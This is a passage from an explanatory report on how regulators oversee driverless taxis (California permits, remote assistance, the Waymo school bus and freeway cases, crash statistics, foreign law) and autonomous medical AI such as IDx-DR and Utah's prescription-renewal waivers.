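If the DMV is satisfied, it issues a deployment permit, which lets the company offer the service commercially. The law blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV a lot of discretion. A taxi company also answers to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which was adding new areas and a new vehicle.

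Few companies complete all the stages. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received one to test without a driver, and three that had received one to deploy driverless cars.

A deployment permit has no expiry date, but it covers only the service that the DMV approved. The company must apply again before it adds a new area, type of road or vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. It usually has to drive another 25,000 test miles first. A company whose permit covers only city streets therefore needs the DMV's approval to run its taxis on freeways, even if its engineers think they are ready.

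### Reports, restrictions and suspensions

Once the service is running, the DMV learns about problems mainly from the company. The company must submit its crash reports and keep for three years the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before each collision. Every quarter, it reports the miles its cars have driven and each time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. These reports do not have to include times when a car stopped, got advice from a remote worker and carried on.

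Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Remote staff must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. These officials, including fire officers, can also close an area to a whole fleet, for example around a fire, without having watched any of its cars. Sierra Daily News reports that the company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, and that cars already inside the area must leave and others must stay out.

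The DMV can restrict a company's operations without shutting it down. It can limit the number of cars, the area, the hours or the types of road, or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The rules define this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

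A company can also lose its permit for misleading the regulator. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A level 4 car should normally pull over after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse because the software did not recognise that she was under the car. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information.

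### When the car is unsure

Suppose a driverless taxi finds a lorry unloading across its lane. It stops and sends a remote worker a question and images from its cameras. The worker answers or suggests a way around. The car's software compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows or rejects it. If the connection fails or no answer comes in time, the car should stop safely.

California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time. A remote assistant can give the car advice, set it a new goal or tell it to make a safe stop. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

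In remote assistance, unlike live supervision, the worker does not normally watch the car between requests. California requires companies to monitor each driverless car's status and connection continuously, but both can appear normal when the car is about to drive into a trench. The worker can help only if the car's software detects a problem. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, nothing triggers a request for help.

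When a car stops and waits for an answer, however, the worker is close to what Baum and Laux call a gate, because the car will not continue until someone replies. A taxi can therefore be fully autonomous for most of a trip but depend on a person's decision for a few seconds. How autonomous a service is in practice depends partly on how often this happens.

### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about the workers who help their vehicles remotely. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies refused to say how often these workers intervene. Without this figure, the public cannot tell whether a car needs help once a month or on every trip. It also cannot tell whether a company is improving its software or just hiring more people to help it.

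Waymo was the only company with remote workers abroad, some of them in the Philippines. These overseas workers make up half of its remote staff and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office argues that people who influence cars on American roads should have passed a test on American traffic rules. The concern is reasonable, but a company could address it by testing its foreign staff on the rules of the cities they serve.

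Waymo says that its remote workers advise the car but do not drive it, and that the driving system can reject their suggestions. Nearly every other company said much the same about its own staff. The exception was Tesla, whose remote workers may take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

Markey's office also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker.

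| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, workers abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to worker, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

These delays matter much more for remote driving than for remote advice. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. At 35 mph, a car travels about 26 feet during the half second that a signal takes to reach one of Waymo's foreign workers and return. That delay is far too long for someone steering around a child, but it makes almost no difference if the car has already stopped, and the worker will probably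 take much longer than that to think. The delay is more troubling at Tesla, whose workers can drive the cars remotely, and the company gave no figure for it. Even at 10 mph, a car moves more than four feet in 300 milliseconds.

Several companies said that their cars are often designed to make a safe stop if they lose contact with the remote worker. Markey's office treats this as an admission that the cars rely on people. They do rely on people to finish the trip, but a car that can stop safely by itself does not need a person to avoid a crash. The office's argument is stronger where stopping is dangerous, such as in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine, because a car that cannot decide what to do there needs good advice quickly.

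In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to investigate. He was also drafting a bill to set standards for remote assistance, covering delays, workers' location and qualifications, and reporting. Each driverless company already reports its average and maximum delays to California's DMV as part of its safety case, so a regulator can know more about remote assistance than the public does.

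### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 that casts doubt on this assurance.

Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. The worker answered no, and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A car behind it did the same, but nobody was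 hurt.

If the car had stayed where it was until the bus left, it would have broken no law and at worst caused a delay. Instead, the worker's help turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Mistakes of this kind can make human review do more harm than good.

The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent this. The reason may be that if the software cannot tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a remote worker's answer unless new evidence comes in. The safeguard should work better when the advice conflicts with something the car detects clearly, such as a solid wall across the suggested path. For questions about children and school buses, a company could require a second worker to confirm any answer that allows the car to move.

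Markey's office asked whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had played a part. The worker was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of foreign staff does not explain this mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It may find that the images were poor, the worker was rushed or the question was badly designed. Blaming the worker alone before then would risk creating another moral crumple zone.

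The incident was one of many. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency opened an investigation in October 2025, after the media reported that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but the problem continued. By January, Austin's school district had counted about two dozen cases, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo replied that none had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus on the morning of the incident. But a company can correct a fault across its whole fleet, which makes it harder to excuse the same fault after a recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally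 passing Austin school bus* describes another case on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of a fault that the company had already tried to correct. After Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May, the company paused freeway rides in several cities. In June, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It resumed freeway service later in the year.

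Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The DMV's wording matches Article 3.8's ground for restricting a permit immediately. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing.

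Waymo noted that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them largely isolated. The lack of injuries and collisions matters when judging the company's overall safety record, but it does not answer the DMV's legal finding, because an imminent hazard requires only that severe injury be substantially likely if operations continue. A regulator that had to wait for an injury could not prevent the first construction worker from being hurt. Whether the incidents were isolated is more relevant to the finding, and the DMV's main evidence that they were not is that they happened again after the corrections in May and June.

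Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV has set no date for their return. Its order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continue. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so on those roads it has gone back to the first stage of California's permit process.

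This is an example of a regulator exercising ultimate human control. The DMV learned of a pattern, decided that the company's corrections had failed and, within six days of the Route 101 incident, withdrew permission for one type of road while leaving the rest of the service in place. Nobody at the DMV watched the cars or could have stopped one of them. The workers behind the cones, who had never agreed to share their workplace with driverless cars, depended on someone having the power to withdraw that permission.

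The order also shows how slowly such control works compared with a moving car. On Interstate 280, the car slowed down only because a police officer was in the right place. The DMV had allowed Waymo back onto the freeways after the May incidents, but the fix was inadequate. A regulator needs evidence that a fault is gone before it lifts a restriction, and a few months without a reported incident may not be enough if the situation that triggers the fault is uncommon.

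### Where other laws place the person

In the United States, the federal government regulates how cars are built, while states decide who may operate them. Many federal safety standards are written for cars with drivers and require equipment such as a brake pedal and mirrors. In July 2026, federal regulators granted Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, an exemption for its cars, which have no steering wheel. In California, a company with such an exemption still needs state permits. Remote staff matter more when a car has no steering wheel, because a police officer cannot get in and drive it out of the way. California requires that remote staff be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs.

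Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, requires a human "technical supervisor" for every driverless vehicle. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to switch off the driving system from outside. When the vehicle cannot continue within its normal rules, it proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the information needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The vehicle must not follow an instruction that would endanger people, and must make a safe stop instead. It must also stop if it loses its radio connection. An official must approve the operating area beforehand.

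Germany's technical supervisor is similar to Waymo's remote assistance, except that German law creates the role and its duties, while American companies have largely designed their own. The German rules might not have prevented the Austin incident, because a technical supervisor can also misread a picture of a school bus. But they do make it clearer who has to decide and what information that person should have.

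Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how a vehicle drives. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems, such as a breakdown or a passenger in distress. The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold or falsify important safety information, the kind of conduct the DMV alleged against Cruise. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones, not to assign blame. In June 2025, the government said the full system would start in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

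A regulator can hold a licensed organisation responsible for staffing, training and equipment as well as individual decisions, which is an advantage over relying on a single supervisor. The risk is that the regulator loses sight of the people doing the work. A licence can require enough competent staff, but the regulator still has to check how many vehicles each of them handles at busy times, such as Friday nights.

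China is adding a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4. A level 3 standard has to cover how the car warns its driver and what happens if the driver does not respond. China has so far moved cautiously with private cars. It approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025, and only for certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

China's transport ministry went further than the other regimes in setting staffing levels for driverless taxis. Its 2023 trial guidelines let a company replace the safety officer on board with a remote one if the city agrees, but each remote officer may be responsible for no more than three cars. This limit makes the service more expensive, and the right number surely depends on how often the cars need help. A regulator would need to know that frequency to relax the limit safely, but all seven American companies refused to give it to Senator Markey.

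## Whether being safer than a human driver is enough

Requirements for permits and test miles, along with staffing limits, delay driverless cars. If the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, people die because of the delay. This is the strongest argument for full autonomy, and driving is the best place to test it because driverless cars have now covered hundreds of millions of miles around members of the public.

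The argument for allowing driverless cars once they are safer than human drivers depends on three premises. A driverless mile must do less harm than a human one, driverless miles must replace human ones, and waiting must not produce a better car soon enough to make up for the lives lost in the meantime.

### The cost of waiting

The best-known estimates for this argument come from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They modeled American road deaths under three policies, which allowed driverless cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. Because nobody knew how fast the cars would spread or improve, the model covered 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles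 sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10 percent policy saved more lives than the other two in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all conditions explored over 30 years.

That result depends on cars improving faster once they are on the road. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars do a tenth of its driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer prevent 400 deaths a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer prevent 3,600. If the country admits the 10 percent safer cars now and they never improve, it saves 4,000 lives in ten years. If it instead waits ten years for the 90 percent safer cars, it makes up the difference in another 15 months. Early admission saves more lives in the long run only if developers learn something from driving in traffic that they would not learn from further testing.

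A bad early crash could also slow the deployment of driverless cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to reduce public confidence and end both companies' driverless programmes.

### Waymo's injury figures

In 2017, it was still a hypothesis that a driverless car could be safer than a human driver. Waymo reports that its cars had traveled 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

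| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row means about 180 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts more than 1,000. The last means about three where it predicts 58.

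To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded centres have more crashes than suburbs. They then raise the human injury-crash count, because an estimate used by NHTSA suggests that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

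Waymo has an interest in showing that its cars are safer than human drivers, but outsiders can check much of its work. Its researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the list of crashes, which comes from reports that NHTSA requires. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also tested whether Waymo has fewer injury claims because its vehicles are newer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving the newest cars.

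Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Companies must report even minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22 percent for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and in 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

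The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27, because they used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is about half the lower figure. Waymo therefore has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers under either method, though the size of the difference depends heavily on which is used.

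The figures also include almost no driving in snow and none on freeways, so they cannot be used to answer the concerns behind California's freeway order. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS kept in its analysis were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen just as much. The cars also had remote staff to help them, and Waymo credits this assistance with part of its ability to expand safely, so its record is not evidence that the software would do as well alone.

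Waymo's statistics also miss some harm because they include only crashes in which its car is touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in a lane with no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. The human benchmark also leaves out cars that were not touched, but human drivers seldom stop in a freeway lane for no visible reason.

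Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymos made mistakes, they usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but deaths are much rarer. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

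e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* equals ln 20, which is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The same rule gives the distance a fleet must drive without an event to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement in a police-reported crash | 4.06 per million miles | 740,000 |
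| Involvement in an injury crash | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million |
| Involvement in a fatal crash | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million |
| Death, counted nationally | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

The first three rates come from the human crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted in Waymo's cities. Kalra and Susan Paddock used the last rate in *Driving to Safety* (2016). California's 50,000 test miles per phase fall far short of even the mileage in the first row.

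At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo cars during the company's 271.3 million miles, which would otherwise almost satisfy the last row. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, notes that federal records contain no earlier fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. According to the federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian. The motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and died in hospital.

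A third death came after the period the mileage covers. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV hit a pedestrian in August 2026 and threw him about 30 feet into the side of a Waymo that had slowed to 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault.

A fair comparison has to include these crashes, even though Waymo's cars apparently did not cause them, because the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is twice the national death rate.

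That comparison is unfair to Waymo. The national figure counts each death once and divides by the miles driven by all vehicles, while a fleet's tally includes every fatal crash that any of its cars is in. The third row of the table is a better comparison. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and Waymo's cars were in at least two. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. If Waymo's count is missing a third fatal crash, the relevant chance is that of three or fewer, which is about 15 percent. The record suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance but does not establish it. Waymo also says that it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths.

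Even this calculation assumes the rate stays constant. Waymo keeps updating its software and pools the miles from every version, even though a new version could be safer or less safe than the last. A regulator that demanded 136 million clean miles from each version would never approve an update, including one that fixed a dangerous fault.

### Companies that do not publish their miles

Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. Its competitors report crashes but do not publish their driverless miles, so their crash rates cannot be calculated, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

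Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Without the number of miles driven, nobody outside the company can calculate 3/*n*. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes. Over the August-to-March period, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two. These counts include cars with a safety driver on board. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

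In China, Baidu's taxi service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that total.

### What an average leaves out

Even if Waymo's figures are right and carry over to deaths, a driverless car may still fail in ways that people seldom do. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Almost any human driver would have moved. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because Cruise's car had dragged a woman. If so, that change helped to keep the car on the teenager's foot.

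The injury count already includes the teenager, and a strange injury hurts no more than a familiar one. But the kind of accident still matters, because people have learned to protect themselves from the mistakes human drivers make. Parents teach children to catch the driver's eye before crossing, for example, which does not work when the car is empty. A good average is also a poor reason to leave a known fault unfixed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 over school bus safety. The agency did not have to show that human drivers behave better around school buses.

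A fault in a fleet also differs from a fault in a driver because every car may share it. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes one such case from June 2026. In Wuhan in April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across the city at around the same time, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

Past miles are a poor guide to the risk of a rare fault that affects many cars at once. If a fleet has a 1 percent chance each year of receiving a faulty update that kills 100 people, such updates will cause an average of one death a year, but none in 99 years out of 100. The 3/*n* rule does not account for this risk, because it assumes that crashes happen independently. Shared updates also make it easier to fix faults across the whole fleet, which is not possible with a human problem such as driver fatigue. A sensible precaution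 is to send each update to a few cars first.

Average safety can also improve while some people face more risk. In a city where 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year, for example, new cars might cut occupant deaths to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30. Total deaths would fall by 30 percent, but the risk to pedestrians would rise by 50 percent. Waymo's figures instead show a proportionally larger reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians than in injury crashes overall, with seven such crashes compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues could not confirm this because their data included only one crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists. Waymo's published comparison does not separate children from adults.

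### The child in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision, after which a remote worker called the emergency services, raises the question of children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo had just dropped off its passenger in front of an elementary school and was empty. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

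Waymo says the car slowed to less than 6 mph before the impact. According to Ramesh, the company also cited a peer-reviewed model as evidence that a fully attentive human driver would probably have hit the girl at a higher speed. If that is correct, the software reacted better than a person could have.

But this comparison covers only the car's response after the girl appeared, not its speed beforehand. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only 40 feet earlier. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount for each foot it covers. Here that square fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. Because 15² is only 225, a car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached her. This is a rough estimate based on Waymo's own figures, but it shows how much the outcome depended on the speed chosen before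 anyone was in danger. A child is likely to step out from a line of parents' cars outside a school at drop-off time.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency plans to examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones. The notice contains no findings, and the NTSB has not yet named a probable cause.

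The case exposes a weakness in "safer than a human" as a standard. A court would ask whether a driver who hit a child had taken reasonable care. It would not excuse the driver just because the average driver would have hit her harder. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can be safer than average and still not be "safe". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a higher standard, the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. A company can also often improve on the average easily, for instance by having its whole fleet slow to 10 mph outside schools at drop-off time. The company decided how fast its cars should pass a school, so the empty driver's seat does not create a responsibility gap here.

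### People who never agreed

One objection to driverless cars is that bystanders, such as a girl whose school they pass, never agreed to them. The usual reply is that she never agreed to human drivers either. States license teenagers and let exhausted parents drive, and pedestrians have no say in it. If a passenger would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, banning the driverless one exposes the girl to a greater risk, also without her consent. This reply rules out giving bystanders a veto, since requiring everyone's consent would forbid all driving.

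The reply works only where driverless miles replace human-driven ones. A ride that replaces a walk adds a new risk, as does an empty trip between passengers. With an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, a fleet could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. For a car that is only 10 percent safer, Kalra and Groves' lowest threshold, about 11 percent more driving would cancel the benefit.

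The two risks also differ in who benefits from them. Most adults who cross a street also drive or ride on it, so they impose risks on each other and share the benefits. A taxi company puts its cars among people who may never use them and keeps the fares. That is a good reason to make the company compensate injured bystanders without a long argument over fault, but hardly a reason to prefer a system that injures more of them.

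Legislatures and regulators that accept a risk on bystanders' behalf need to know how large it is. Waymo's figures let them judge the risk of injury on city streets, but not yet the risk of death. For other companies, the public cannot check even the risk of injury. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and location, and whether a person was supervising the car.

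## AI that prescribes and diagnoses

Regulators of medical AI can start by requiring a doctor's approval before the software acts, because most patients can wait a few hours for a decision to be checked, whereas a car cannot wait for approval at every turn. They can then compare the software's choices with the doctor's and withdraw the doctor in stages if the two agree often enough. However, they have much less evidence than the regulators of driverless taxis. Utah's pilots start with a hundred or a few hundred patients, and a bad prescription may cause harm months after anyone has looked at it.

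### Diagnosing eye disease

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first allowed software to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The system, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in twelve months.

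Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues reported the trial in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialists then used better photographs and scans to judge who really had more than mild disease.

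The researchers had complete results for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After adjusting for how they had recruited participants, they estimated its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) at 87.2 percent and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) at 90.7 percent. Both exceeded the minimums they had set in advance, which were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

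A specialist sees everyone the software flags, so each of the 65 false alarms meant an unnecessary visit. Nobody checks the people it clears, and about 4 percent of them (25 of 581) had the disease. That risk is tolerable largely because retinopathy usually develops slowly and another test follows in a year. The FDA also excluded people with symptoms such as blurred vision, who need a specialist anyway.

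The FDA has since cleared at least two competitors to IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore): EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. One product's good trial result is weak evidence that others work well. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven screening algorithms, not all of them cleared in the US, on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51 to 86 percent. Clinics have been slow to adopt the technology. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 US insurance claims for autonomous eye tests up to mid-2023, although some 38 million Americans have diabetes.

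The best argument for these systems is that many patients never see a specialist. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (2024), by Risa Wolf and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 164 patients aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI test during a diabetes appointment completed it, but only 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor instead had an examination within the study period.

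European regulators have let software work alone on similar tasks. ChestLink, which received its European safety mark in 2022, reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds them normal. Like the eye tests, it mainly removes the doctor from cases where it finds nothing wrong. Prescribing software, by contrast, acts on the patient directly, and a wrong decision can lead someone to take a drug they should not.

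### Utah's waivers

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to test AI products that existing state rules would block. The scheme is open to any industry, though most of its pilots so far are medical. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its *Regulatory Relief Process* describe how a medical company gets a waiver:

1. The company explains what its product does and which state rule stands in the way.
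2. The office assesses the risk and sends the proposal to outside clinicians.
3. A working group of the state medical board and other licensing boards comment on it.
4. The company revises its plan, usually several times, and provides a working version that the office can try to break.
5. The office and the agency that regulates the profession sign an agreement, which lasts up to 12 months and which they can extend.
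6. The company reports every month, and the office audits it and can end the agreement at any time.

The third step is new because the medical board's working group did not exist when Doctronic, the first company to get a medical waiver, went through the process.

A waiver is a promise not to enforce certain rules for one company, one product and one set of tasks. It does not license the software to practise medicine. By October 2026 the office had also approved August AI and Legion Health to handle renewals, Nolla Health to treat acne, and Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor exercises. According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions only for stable patients who already have a treatment plan from a psychiatrist.

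### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic and Utah signed their contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the signed version despite its title, lists 192 drugs. They treat common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and include contraceptives and blood thinners. The state later removed flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, leaving 190. The list contains no controlled substances, and the company also left out injections. The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

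A patient first proves their identity and photographs the drug's label or bottle. The software then checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. Next it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

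The software must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may be having a reaction to the drug. It also hands over the case if there is a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. But if the software cannot match the patient to the label, it offers only an email address for technical support.

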